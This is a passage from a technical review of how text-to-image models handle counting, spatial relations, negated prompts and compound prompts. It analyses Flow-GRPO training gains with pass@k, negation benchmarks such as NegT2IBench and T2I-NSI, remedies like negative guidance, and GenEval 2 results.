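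Bhatnagar points out that the training prompts only ever count one class, and suggests this as a possible reason without having tested it. Alternatively, the pictures may need too many objects. "Three books and four bottles" needs seven, and no training prompt included more than four. Testing "two books and two bottles" would help separate the two explanations. That prompt has two counts but only four objects, so if the trained model still did badly, the second count would be the likely problem.

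The other rows show that training on templates can help even when the structure changes. Flow-GRPO's training prompts never combine a colour with a position, yet accuracy on that combination rose from 14.2% to 73.4%. Accuracy on prompts with three coloured objects also rose a lot, although the training prompts never had more than two. Accuracy on a structural variant can therefore rise almost as much as on the template or hardly at all, and the number of added parts doesn't predict which.

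The trained model still rarely succeeds on prompts with two counts, but it can solve some of them given enough attempts. In up to 128 attempts per prompt, it produced a correct picture for four two-count prompts that the original model never got right, while the reverse happened for one.

### Old ability made reliable, or new ability

The comparison with best-of-16 raises the question of how much of the whole GenEval gain the original model could already have achieved. A picker can overlook a correct image, so Zhang and Liu used pass@k, which assumes a perfect picker. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k images for a prompt is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

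Suppose a model draws n images and m of them are correct. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 - C(n - m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k images picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 4 correct images out of 32, pass@1 is 0.125, but pass@8 is about 0.70. A model can look weak on its first attempt and still succeed on most prompts if it gets eight tries.

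Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts before Flow-GRPO training, and another 32 after it. They call a gain "sharpening" if the original model can match it with more attempts and pass@32 hardly rises, meaning that training has made existing successes more frequent. They call it "unlocking" if the original model can't match one attempt by the trained model even with 32 attempts.

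| Skill | Original, pass@1 | Original, pass@32 | Trained, pass@1 | Original images needed to match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 8 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | more than 32 |

These scores are lower than the published ones because Zhang and Liu required the exact number of every object, whereas GenEval usually accepts extras.

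Counting is a typical case of sharpening. Accuracy on prompts outside the training set rose from 0.55 to 0.94. The original model could have matched that with eight attempts and a perfect picker. It already drew the right number of objects some of the time, and training made it do so nearly every time. The first four skills in the table follow this pattern. Attribute binding is mixed, because its pass@32 also rose, from 0.90 to 0.98.

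Position is different because the original model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 position prompts, and the trained model got those same prompts right 93% of the time. With 128 attempts per prompt, the original model reached only 0.89, below the trained model's score on its first attempt. The original model could often draw the objects but put them in the wrong places. When it drew both objects for one of the 31 prompts, it arranged them correctly 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training.

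Bhatnagar found a similar split using human judges. A person looking through up to eight images from the original model found a correct one for 52% of position prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. Across all other prompts, about three images from the original model were enough to match one from the trained model. This agreement matters because Zhang and Liu relied entirely on the detector that had supplied the training reward.

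Training seems to "unlock" some prompts that the original model could already draw correctly, though very rarely. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts, most of them about position, that only the trained model solved within 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved half of them.

### How a model learns what it never got right

Unlocking seems to conflict with the training loop, in which the model learns by comparing better images with worse ones. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 24 images contains no success about 79% of the time. From such a group, the model can still learn to draw both objects, since those earn part of the reward, but it can't learn the right arrangement.

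Zhang and Liu's explanation is that all prompts share one set of model parameters. The relation word has little effect on the original model's output, which is why it fails on many position prompts. When it happens to succeed on some of them, the resulting update also improves its results on the others. They didn't measure this mechanism directly, but they ran a small training experiment that bears on it.

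A new model was trained only on position prompts, with 20 object classes left out. After 26,000 images, its accuracy had risen only from 0.17 to about 0.25, both for objects seen in training and for new ones. After 78,000 images, it was 0.53 for prompts whose two objects had both appeared in training and 0.40 for prompts whose objects were both new. The gap was wider on prompts that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts, with 0.45 for trained objects and 0.14 for new ones.

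The model was thus learning "left of" partly object by object, but it had not simply memorised its training prompts. Among the prompts with familiar objects, it scored 0.53 both on the 50 that had appeared in training and on the 9 that had not.

The experiment was a single run, and progress stalled for both groups over the next 17,000 images. The lag for new objects may shrink with more training, since the model in Liu and colleagues' larger experiment scored 0.84 on position with classes it had not been trained on.

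Bhatnagar also found, on 33 prompts with large gains, that training had most of its effect early in the drawing process. When the trained model drew the first 8 of 40 steps and the original model drew the rest, the pictures kept 89% of the gain. With the order reversed, they kept only 30%. The early steps set the rough composition, so on these prompts training mostly changed where things go.

The compositions also became more alike. Zhang and Liu measured how much eight images of the same prompt differ from one another, and the average fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after training. The drop was largest for position, from 0.39 to 0.22. Some of this is expected, because fewer layouts put a cup left of an umbrella than don't. Still, a model that produces one standard layout for "left of" may handle a paraphrase well but do badly on a prompt that needs the same relation in a more crowded scene.

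Knowing whether training sharpened or unlocked a skill isn't enough to predict which other prompts will improve. Training sharpened counting, and the gain extended to new objects but mostly not to prompts with two counts. The gain in position, a skill that training unlocked, extended to prompts that also specify colours. Testers can't infer template overfitting from pass@k on the template alone, so they have to measure the variants as well.

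### More varied training prompts

If the model handles prompts with two counts badly because it was trained only on prompts with one, the obvious remedy is to train it on more varied prompts. Varying the objects, the wording or the structure would each help with a different problem.

Training on more kinds of object would probably help with position, given how much faster Zhang and Liu's model learned relations between objects it had practised, but it seems less important for counting. Flow-GRPO used 29% of its training samples for counting but drew them from only 160 distinct prompts, and that was enough to bring accuracy on unseen counting prompts to 0.94. Even with another thousand kinds of object, each prompt built from "a photo of three [object]s" would still contain only one count.

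Developers already vary the wording. For reconstruction training, *Reconstruction Alignment* used 360 language-model-written versions of the instruction "Describe the image in detail" to keep the image model from depending on one phrasing. These may help the model handle paraphrases, but because all 360 ask for the same thing, they give it no practice in working out a different scene from a sentence. Richer captions don't necessarily help either. In the same paper, Harmon's GenEval score fell from 74.76 to 74.05 and its DPG-Bench score from 80.89 to 80.67 after fine-tuning on MidjourneyV6 with denser captions.

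Two-count prompts call for structural variety, and the experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could replace some of Flow-GRPO's single-count prompts with two-count ones, keep the total amount of training the same, and hold out three-count prompts for the final test. The existing reward scores the count of each requested object, so the experiment would need no new checker. The original Flow-GRPO training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but Bhatnagar cites a newer method that reaches the same GenEval score in about 90 hours on faster chips.

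If accuracy rose on prompts with two counts but stayed low on prompts with three, the model would have learned only one more template, whereas a rise on both would mean the added structure had taught it something more general about counting. Negation would need its own version of the test, because none of Flow-GRPO's training templates includes an instruction to leave something out.

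## Negated prompts

Image generators prompted with "a desk without a lamp" often include the lamp anyway. The problem starts with their training captions.

### Why the lamp appears

People rarely write captions about what a picture lacks. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched several caption collections for negation words and checked samples of the matches by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a very large set of web images, negate something that a viewer could check in the picture. Their estimate was also 0.1% for COCO, but 3.2% for the training data of Molmo, a model that answers questions about images. For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

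Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found negation words in 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M. Many captions that contain negation words don't use them to describe the image. One caption was about how readers would not fail at cooking ribs, and another was about how to change a car battery without losing settings.

Collecting more captions is unlikely to fix this, because the shortage comes from how people communicate. Someone describing a photo of a dog and a cat has no reason to add that there are no parrots. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) looked at photos that five people had each described. When any of the five used a negation, usually only one did (86% of such photos in Flickr30K and 72% in COCO). Kamath and colleagues found that scaling up image-understanding models and their training data did not by itself teach them to handle negation, but captions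 from people instructed to include negation did help. They didn't test whether the same captions would help an image generator.

The next obstacle is the text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns the prompt into numbers. If it turns "a red cup" and "a cup that is not red" into nearly the same numbers, the rest of the model has little information to distinguish them. The evidence for this is indirect. Park and colleagues tested CLIP, which some image generators use as their text encoder, on photos of faces. For each photo, CLIP had to choose between two captions, such as "a photo of a person wearing glasses" and the same caption with "not" before "wearing". Its average accuracy over 40 attributes was 60.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model picks the right label out of 1,000 for ordinary photos 73.4% of the time.

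CLIP fails to match "not" with the right pictures, but it could still encode a caption and its negation quite differently. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* cites later work that found a direction for negation in CLIP's encodings, so they may retain some information about it. Many recent generators also combine CLIP with a second encoder such as T5, so CLIP's weakness can't account for all their failures.

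Other words in the prompt can also cause the unwanted object to appear. Park, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Negation without Confusion*, report that image generators tend to draw bread when the prompt is "a bakery with no bread", but reliably leave it out of an ordinary room. They argue that bakeries are so closely associated with bread in the training data that the word "bakery" alone suggests bread. The word "desk" may suggest a lamp in the same way.

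### The same statement, positive and negated

*NegT2IBench* measures how much negation lowers performance. Each of its 4,800 prompts contains up to two positive and up to two negated statements about colour, material or one of four kinds of relation between objects. For example, "a photo of a red cup" contains one positive statement, and "a photo of a non-red cup" contains one negated statement. Both prompts name a single object, so the number of objects can't explain a difference in performance between them.

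Eleven model configurations generated four images for every prompt, for a total of 211,200. An image passes only if every named object appears in the right number and every statement is true of the image. The table shows the percentage of images that passed.

| Model | One positive | One negated | Two positive | Two negated | Two of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
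| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8 | 29.0 | 49.0 | 14.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 19.1 | 5.2 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2 | 48.7 | 41.7 | 28.1 | 6.2 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 41.2 | 25.1 | 8.4 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7 | 31.4 | 41.5 | 14.3 | 4.9 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 57.9 | 47.5 | 29.3 | 23.8 | 3.8 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 4.7 |
| HiDream-I1 | 54.8 | 43.9 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 4.1 |
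| SD 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 | 7.3 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| SD 1.5 with NegationCLIP | 35.7 | 44.3 | 8.8 | 15.5 | 0.5 |

Nine of the eleven models did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement, by 22.7 points on average. The top model also changed, from FLUX.2-dev on positive statements (76.3%) to Janus-Pro-7B on negated ones (54.8%).

Adding statements to a prompt lowered the scores whether or not the statements were negated. The best score fell from 76.3% with one statement to 50.1% with two, 17.9% with three and 8.4% with four. A failure on a long prompt that contains "not" may therefore be due more to the prompt's length than to the negation.

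Statements failed most often because the picture showed something the prompt had ruled out. This accounted for 41.5% of the 280,067 failed statements, while positive statements that the picture contradicted accounted for 25.9%. Most of the rest involved missing or extra objects. Half of the statements in the benchmark were negated, and the picture showed the ruled-out feature for almost half of those.

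The effect of negation varied a lot between categories:

| Category | Negated example | Change in accuracy from positive to negated (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | a non-red cup | -53.7 |
| Material | a non-glass cup | -17.0 |
| Relative size | the backpack is not bigger than the parking meter | -16.6 |
| Direction | the backpack is not above the parking meter | -14.6 |
| Distance | the backpack is not far from the parking meter | -2.6 |
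| Depth | the backpack is not in front of the parking meter | +2.3 |

Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3% for colour, but only from 45.8% to 43.2% for distance, which the benchmark calls proximity. These scores don't show that models understand negated distances but not negated colours.

### Models that do better have more to lose

A model can satisfy a negated prompt by accident. Cups rarely fly, so almost any picture of a cup satisfies "a cup that is not flying". *NegT2IBench* reduces this problem by having a language model choose colours, materials and relations that the objects could plausibly have. It also requires named objects to appear, so a model can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench.

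Even with these precautions, the size of a model's drop is a poor measure of how well it handles negation. Suppose two models ignore the "non" in "non-red" and always draw the right objects, but one gets requested colours right 75% of the time and the other 55%. They would pass 25% and 45% of negated prompts, so the model that is worse at colours would look better at negation. A similar effect probably explains why SD 1.5, the weakest model in the benchmark, scores higher on negated statements than on positive ones.

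Adding a model's positive and negated scores gives a fairer measure of how well it handles negation. Under the benchmark's rules, an image with the right objects satisfies either a statement or its negation, never both, so the two scores of a model that ignored negation would add up to at most 100%. If the sum exceeds 100% and the positive and negated prompts are otherwise equally hard, negation reduced the frequency of the forbidden feature by at least the excess.

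FLUX.2-dev's scores add up to 118.9, BLIP3-o NEXT's to 115.9 and Janus-Pro's to 110.0, so Janus-Pro's lead on negated statements doesn't show that it responds to negation better than FLUX.2-dev. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-klein total 102.7 and 101.8. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so those two models may not respond to negation at all. A total below 100 is harder to interpret, because missing or extra objects lower both scores.

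Colour has the biggest drop of any category, but the same sum for colour is 116.3, so negation must have made the forbidden colour at least 16 points less common. For distance, the sum is only 89.0. Across the whole benchmark, the checker could evaluate 30,620 negated distance statements, and 48% passed. Since every pair of objects counts as either near or far, guessing at random would do about as well. Distance wording probably has little effect on the models' output, whether or not the prompt negates it.

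Depth seems to improve under negation because of how the benchmark treats unclear cases. If two objects are at about the same depth, neither is in front, so "in front of" fails and "not in front of" passes. Of the successful negated depth statements, 55.5% passed this way. The pictures satisfy the prompt, but they are weak evidence that the model followed it.

This complicates the test for template overfitting. Suppose training raises a model's score on "a red cup" from 60% to 90%. If the model always draws a cup and ignores "non", its score on "a non-red cup" will fall from 40% to 10%, although it handles negation no worse than before. If the negated score stayed at 40%, that would be a clear improvement. For negation, testers should therefore track the sum of the two scores during training, as well as the gain on each.

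Flow-GRPO would be a good test case for this because its trained model and the original are both available, and *NegT2IBench* takes its colours from GenEval and its objects from the same COCO classes. "A photo of a non-red cup" is therefore a structural variant of a template used in Flow-GRPO's training.

### Measuring how much disappears

T2I-NSI, the benchmark in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, measures the effect of negation directly. Its index for a pair of prompts is

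index = presence under the positive prompt - presence under the negated prompt

Three automatic checkers each give a confidence score from 0 to 1 that a picture shows the concept. CLIP compares the picture with a description, InstructBLIP answers a question about it, and GroundingDINO looks for the described object. The presence score is the median of the three scores. An index of 1 would mean that the concept always appears when requested and never appears when negated.

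One pair of prompts describes an ambulance on a rural highway and then the same highway where "there is not an ambulance on the road". Suppose, for illustration, that the checkers rate the first picture 0.61, 0.96 and 0.88, for a median of 0.88. If the second picture still contains an ambulance, they might rate it 0.60, 0.93 and 0.85, so the median is 0.85 and the index is 0.03. If the ambulance is gone, the ratings might be 0.58, 0.04 and 0.10, so the median is 0.10 and the index is 0.78. By the actual ratings, all three open models kept the ambulance. When the prompt said that a tiger was absent from a jungle clearing, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image removed it and SD 3.5 did not.

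| Model | Prompt pairs | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 717 | 0.090 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 151,970 | 0.038 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 151,970 | 0.031 |
| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 |
| SD 3.5 Large Turbo | 151,970 | 0.020 |

The closed and open models were tested on different prompts, and Midjourney's prompts all expressed negation with separate words such as "no" and "not". The three open models averaged 0.027 on the 1,200 prompt pairs used for GPT-Image-1.5, so easier prompts don't explain the gap. On its own prompts, Midjourney did no better than the open models.

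The low scores are partly due to the checkers. CLIP rates nearly every picture at about 0.6, so when the other two checkers disagree, the median is usually CLIP's rating and hardly changes from one picture to the next. For more than 70% of prompt pairs, the picture for the positive prompt scored too low for the pair to count as a success or a failure.

Human judges checked 600 results from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. They counted 6.2% as clear successes, compared with 0.5% for the automatic method, so the index somewhat understates the models' performance. But the judges also found the unwanted concept in 87.3% of the negated pictures, which supports the main finding for those two models. The evidence that closed models do better comes only from the automatic scores.

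When models fail on negation, they usually draw the concept, such as a lamp, both when the prompt asks for it and when the prompt forbids it. They almost never draw it only when it is forbidden. The automatic method found five such cases among about 456,000. That count was bound to be low, because a case qualifies only if the picture for the positive prompt scores below 0.3, which happened for about 0.6% of pairs. But the human judges had no such restriction and still found only three cases in 600.

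The newest closed models in either benchmark, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, date from 2025, so the best image generators of late 2026 may do better. The gap between open and closed models in T2I-NSI suggests that progress is possible, though both closed models were far from reliable.

### The missing control prompt

Neither benchmark includes a control prompt that leaves out the negated feature, such as "a cup" for "a non-red cup", to show what a model draws by default. The invented percentages below show how often three models that handle "non-red" differently might draw a red cup.

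| Response to "non-red" | "a red cup" | "a cup" | "a non-red cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| Ignores the whole phrase | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Ignores only "non" | 90 | 15 | 90 |

Without the middle column, a tester who saw 15% red cups might conclude that the model had suppressed red when it had ignored the instruction. The control prompt wouldn't help with "a cup that is not flying", because it would produce almost no flying cups, so a model that ignored the instruction would produce the same pictures as one that followed it.

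The real colour results in *NegT2IBench* look most like the last row. Negated colour prompts failed 68.7% of the time and positive ones 15%, so missing or extra objects probably explain no more than 15 points of the negated failures. If so, the forbidden colour appeared in between 54% and 69% of the pictures. The benchmark uses ten colours about equally often, so a model that ignored the colour in the prompt and drew every object in its usual one would produce the forbidden colour about 10% of the time if the pairings were random. That rate is probably higher in practice, because the language model chose plausible colours for each object, but it seems unlikely to reach 54%. This is good evidence that naming a colour makes it more likely to appear, even in a phrase that rules it out.

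*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) already has most of the prompts needed for a proper test of negation. It includes 930 prompts that leave an attribute open, such as "The dog plays in the grass", and 14,641 that specify one, such as "The brown dog plays in the grass". For each attribute, it measures how strongly the attribute shows up in the pictures compared with the alternatives, for example brown compared with black and white. The Does-It score uses the open prompts to measure what a model draws by default, and the Can-It score uses the specific prompts to measure what it can draw on request. The only prompts missing are negated ones, such as "The dog that is not brown plays in the grass".

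A model's default choices can make a negated prompt very easy or very hard. Teotia and colleagues found that larger models were better at drawing attributes on request but produced less variety when the prompt left the choice open. If a model makes nearly every table wooden, it will pass "a non-metal table" by default, while "a non-wooden table" will test whether it can follow the negation. Testers who choose only the first kind of prompt will overestimate how well the model handles negation.

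### Remedies

One approach is to repair the text encoder. In *Know "No" Better*, Park and colleagues trained a version of CLIP, called NegationCLIP, on negated captions. For most of these captions, a language model suggested an object that might be in a photo, a second model confirmed that it wasn't there, and the language model added to the caption that the object was absent. The other captions came from questions about photos where the answer was "no". Training on 229,000 such examples raised the accuracy of the larger standard version of CLIP from 66.9% to 79.6% at choosing between captions that said an object was present or absent.

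That improvement barely carried over to the generated images. When *NegT2IBench* put NegationCLIP into SD 1.5, overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, which is within the margin of error. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two versions used different guidance settings, which control how strongly the prompt influences the image. SD 1.5 is also an old model that often fails at positive prompts. Still, the result suggests that a better encoding of "not red" helps little if the generator hasn't learned to use it.

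Negative guidance avoids the problem by keeping the negation out of the prompt. The user enters "a desk" as the prompt and "lamp" in a separate field for unwanted things. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding What Not to Generate*, give the usual formula. At each step of the drawing process, the model makes one prediction from the prompt, f(p), and one from the unwanted text, f(n), and combines them:

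result = f(n) + λ × (f(p) - f(n))

When λ is greater than 1, the result lies beyond f(p), on the side away from f(n). Suppose one number in the prediction measured how much the picture looked like a lamp, and was 0.4 for "a desk" and 0.9 for "lamp". With λ = 3, the result would be 0.9 + 3 × (0.4 - 0.9) = -0.6, which pushes the picture well away from lamps.

*Negation without Confusion* introduces a remedy called DeRO and compares it with NAG, a form of negative guidance that works inside a model's attention layers. The comparison used FLUX.1 and 480 prompts that excluded an object. An automatic score for following the prompt rose from 0.661 to 0.826 with NAG and to 0.842 with DeRO. For prompts that used "without", it rose from 0.250 to 0.667 with either method. These gains are much larger than those NegationCLIP achieved in SD 1.5, although the models, prompts and scores all differ. The scores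 also come from a model that answers questions about images, and such models can be unreliable about what is absent.

Negative guidance works best when the unwanted thing should be absent from the whole picture. For "a red plate and a non-red cup", entering "red" as unwanted would also make the plate less likely to be red. For "a pelican not riding a bicycle", both the pelican and the bicycle must appear, and only the riding is unwanted.

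It can also help with prompts that contain no negation. In *Guiding What Not to Generate*, Park and colleagues automated the choice of unwanted text. One model checks a picture and explains any errors, another describes it, and a third suggests what to suppress. If a prompt asks for three laptops and the picture has one, "one laptop" may become the unwanted text. The system scored 0.571 on GenEval++, a set of difficult compound prompts, while the best competing model scored 0.371. Some of that gain may come from checking pictures and trying again, and the test doesn't measure whether the generator can follow "without" in a prompt.

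The simplest remedy is to describe the wanted picture in positive terms. "A shoe without laces" can become "a slip-on shoe", and "a desk without a lamp" can become "a bare desk". DeRO builds on this idea by having a language model write several descriptions of the wanted shoe and several of a shoe with laces. It then finds the main direction that each set shares in the text encoder's output, and adjusts the original prompt's encoding to keep the first direction and remove the second. The published comparison doesn't show how well the generator would do given only the positive descriptions as prompts.

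The T2I-NSI results offer some indirect support for rewriting. FLUX.2's index was 0.058 when the negated prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and 0.027 when it used a separate word such as "no" or "not". The other two open models also did best with opposites. Unlike "not clean", which only rules something out, an opposite names something the model can draw.

Rewriting a negated prompt as a positive one can narrow its meaning, since "a blue cup" satisfies "a non-red cup" but excludes every other permitted colour. It also affects what a test measures. If a system turns "a desk without a lamp" into "a bare desk" before passing it to the generator, a correct picture shows that the whole system can handle the request, but not that the generator can handle "without".

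### "Not" and "in-" in language models

Language models also have difficulty with negation, though this may have little to do with the difficulties of image generators. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements such as "Savir must be at the party". Some questions began "Is it incorrect that" and others "Is it not correct that", and a similar pair used "invalid" and "not valid". The average score was 52.3% for questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% for those with "not correct" or "not valid".

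| Model | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 69.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6 | 26.3 |

A score of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, so Sonnet must usually have given the opposite of the expected answer. The models may have been marked wrong for understanding the question as many people would, an explanation that Hasan and colleagues also raise. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" often invites agreement, and someone who answers "yes" means that he probably will be. Sonnet answered "yes" to 84.5% of the "not" questions.

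The word "not" was less of a problem in questions that began "Is it not probable that", which had an average score of 56.5%, about the same as questions with "false" or "incorrect". Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so the scores show how models answer without reasoning first. Models that can reason before they answer, including newer ones, might do much better.

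None of these questions involved drawing. A language model that writes SVG has to write code for everything in the picture, so it could leave out a lamp simply by not writing code for one. That might make "without" easier for it than for an image generator. "An unlit lamp" and "a lamp that is not lit" would be a useful matched pair for testing whether the form of the negation matters in SVG, because both describe the same picture and neither can be read as a rhetorical question.

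## Compound prompts with several objects, attributes and relations

Compound prompts such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" are harder than simple ones partly because they have more parts to get right. The model also has to attach each attribute, number and role to the right object.

### Binding errors and role reversals

Two prompts can contain the same words but describe different pictures, as "a brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat" do. If a model generates a black dog and a brown cat for the first prompt, it has made a binding error. The picture has the right animals and colours, but each colour is on the wrong animal. A check for only a dog, a cat, something brown and something black would pass it.

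A model can also swap the numbers of objects. For the prompt "three apples and four bananas", an image of four apples and three bananas has the right total, but both counts are wrong.

In a role reversal, the objects and the action are right but the wrong object performs the action. A model asked for "a cat chasing a dog" might draw the dog chasing the cat. A tester needs to try both "a cat chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a cat", because a model that ignores word order will still get the more familiar arrangement right. Hardly any picture satisfies both prompts, so such a model's scores on the two would add up to no more than about 100%, the same limit as for a statement and its negation.

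Suppose a model draws "a dog chasing a cat" correctly 92% of the time and "a cat chasing a dog" correctly 10% of the time. A model that ignored who was chasing whom would have scores that add up to at most 100%, so a total of 102% is almost no evidence that this model distinguishes the roles, despite its high first score. If it drew the second prompt correctly 70% of the time, the evidence would be strong.

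### What GenEval 2 asks for

*GenEval 2* has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 atoms. They all follow one flexible template, which starts with an object that can have a number and an attribute, and can add a second and third object using "and" or a relation. "Two metal toys" has three atoms, and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten. The vocabulary consists of 40 objects, 18 attributes, six spatial relations, three verbs and the numbers from two to seven.

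Kamath and colleagues had people check each atom separately for half of the prompts. The table shows the percentages of atoms and of whole prompts that four of the models got right without prompt rewriting.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Numbers | Positions | Verbs | All atoms | Whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 | 84.4 | 31.0 |
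| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 | 82.0 | 26.8 |
| Bagel | 92.9 | 75.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 71.7 | 16.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 67.0 | 15.3 |

The two best models almost always drew the right objects but got about 30% of the numbers wrong. Many of the attribute errors were binding errors. Training captions may partly explain the weak scores on numbers and positions, since *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that counts and spatial relations are scarce in LAION-2B's captions.

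The verb scores are less certain. They are all multiples of 1/45, so they probably rest on only 45 judgments per model, which gives Gemini's score a margin of error of about 10 points. They are also weak evidence about role reversal, because the benchmark doesn't score it separately and combines verbs whose roles a model could reverse, such as "chasing" and "jumping over", with "playing with", which has no roles to reverse.

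### How far chance errors explain the fall

Gemini got 84.4% of atoms right but only 31.0% of whole prompts. If atoms succeed independently, as in the earlier calculation for Qwen-Image, a prompt with k atoms succeeds with probability p^k, where p is the success rate for one atom. For p = 0.844, the average over all eight lengths is

(0.844^3 + 0.844^4 + ... + 0.844^10) / 8 ≈ 0.36

On this calculation, the score would fall by about 49 points, from 84.4% to 36%, even if compound structure caused no special difficulty. It actually fell by 53 points.

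Short and long prompts give different results, though, which the average does not show. The next table compares the percentage of whole prompts each model should satisfy, given its atom score, with the percentage it did satisfy.

| Model | 3 to 6 atoms, expected | 3 to 6 atoms, observed | 7 to 10 atoms, expected | 7 to 10 atoms, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 47.5 | 48.5 | 24.1 | 13.5 |
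| Qwen-Image | 42.0 | 44.5 | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Bagel | 24.0 | 28.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 18.2 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

All four models did at least as well as expected on the short prompts and worse than expected on the long ones. Each half has 200 prompts per model, so Gemini's shortfall of nearly 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Flux had two successes instead of the expected seven or so, which is weaker evidence.

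The calculation treats all atoms as equally hard, but the shortfall remains after correcting for their differences in difficulty. Based on Gemini's separate scores for objects, attributes, numbers, positions and verbs, the expected success rate for the flamingo prompt is 22%, slightly higher than the 18% for an average ten-atom prompt. Gemini satisfied only 4% of ten-atom prompts.

A more likely explanation is that each atom is harder to get right when the image must contain more of them. The flamingo prompt, for example, requires 13. If Gemini got about 85% of atoms right in short prompts and 79% in long ones, the calculation would match both of its observed scores. Those two figures average a little below the measured 84.4%, so this may not fully explain the scores. The published results don't include atom accuracy by prompt length, the data needed to settle the question.

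The calculation also starts from atom scores that people recorded on compound prompts. If a model draws three cows less reliably when the prompt also mentions bicycles, the 84.4% already includes that loss. The formula can therefore measure only the difficulty that the atom scores don't include.

Scores on the original GenEval suggest this could matter. People judged that Gemini satisfied 93.1% of its prompts, or 96.7% with rewriting. These prompts have only one to four atoms, but at 84.4% per atom Gemini would satisfy only about 68% of them. A score of 93.1% requires about 97% per atom. GenEval's atoms may simply be easier, since its counts go no higher than four and all its objects come from COCO. But developers had also had two years to tune their models to its templates, and these scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

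### Does progress on single skills carry over?

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of research on image generators, argues that progress on separate skills doesn't extend to prompts that combine them. It focuses on counting, spatial relations and negation, and attributes the failures to scarce training examples, model architectures poorly suited to exact logic, and metrics that reward plausible pictures. It also describes trade-offs between requirements, where enforcing the layout makes the count wrong.

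They measure the problem with a ratio:

ρ = actual success on the joint prompt / product of the success rates on each skill

A ratio of 1 means that the skills don't interfere with one another, and Vatsa and colleagues suggest calling interference "pronounced" when the ratio is 0.75 or below. In their hypothetical example, a model succeeds 70% of the time on each of three skills. Without interference it would satisfy 34.3% of joint prompts, but it satisfies only about 20%, for a ratio of 0.58.

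When the same ratio is applied to atoms in GenEval 2, all four models have ratios above 1 on prompts of 3 to 6 atoms and below 0.75 on prompts of 7 to 10. Gemini's ratios are 1.02 and 0.56. The survey's claim of interference therefore fits long prompts, but on short ones these models do about as well as their atom scores predict, or better. A stricter test would use atom scores from simple prompts. Those scores would probably be higher, which would lower every ratio.

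Progress on single skills can still raise scores on long prompts, even with interference. If atoms remained independent, raising Gemini's atom accuracy from 84.4% to 95% would double its expected score on whole prompts, from 36% to 72%. Interference would reduce this gain, but only severe interference would cancel it. Flow-GRPO showed interference that severe on prompts with two counts, where the trained model scored 16% instead of the expected 90%.

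*LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark that states its requirements in formal logic, provides some evidence on newer models. Gemini-3-Pro-Image scored a perfect 1.0 on most plain counting templates, but only 0.4 to 0.6 on four of the six templates that add a relation. The hardest template requires every object in a certain position to have a certain property, as in "every cup to the left of the plate is red". Gemini scored 0.2 on it and GPT-Image-2 scored 0. The reported scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests only about five images per template. Gemini's drop could also come from the relation alone, since it is unclear how often the model gets those relations right without a count.

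### Newer scores and training on GenEval 2

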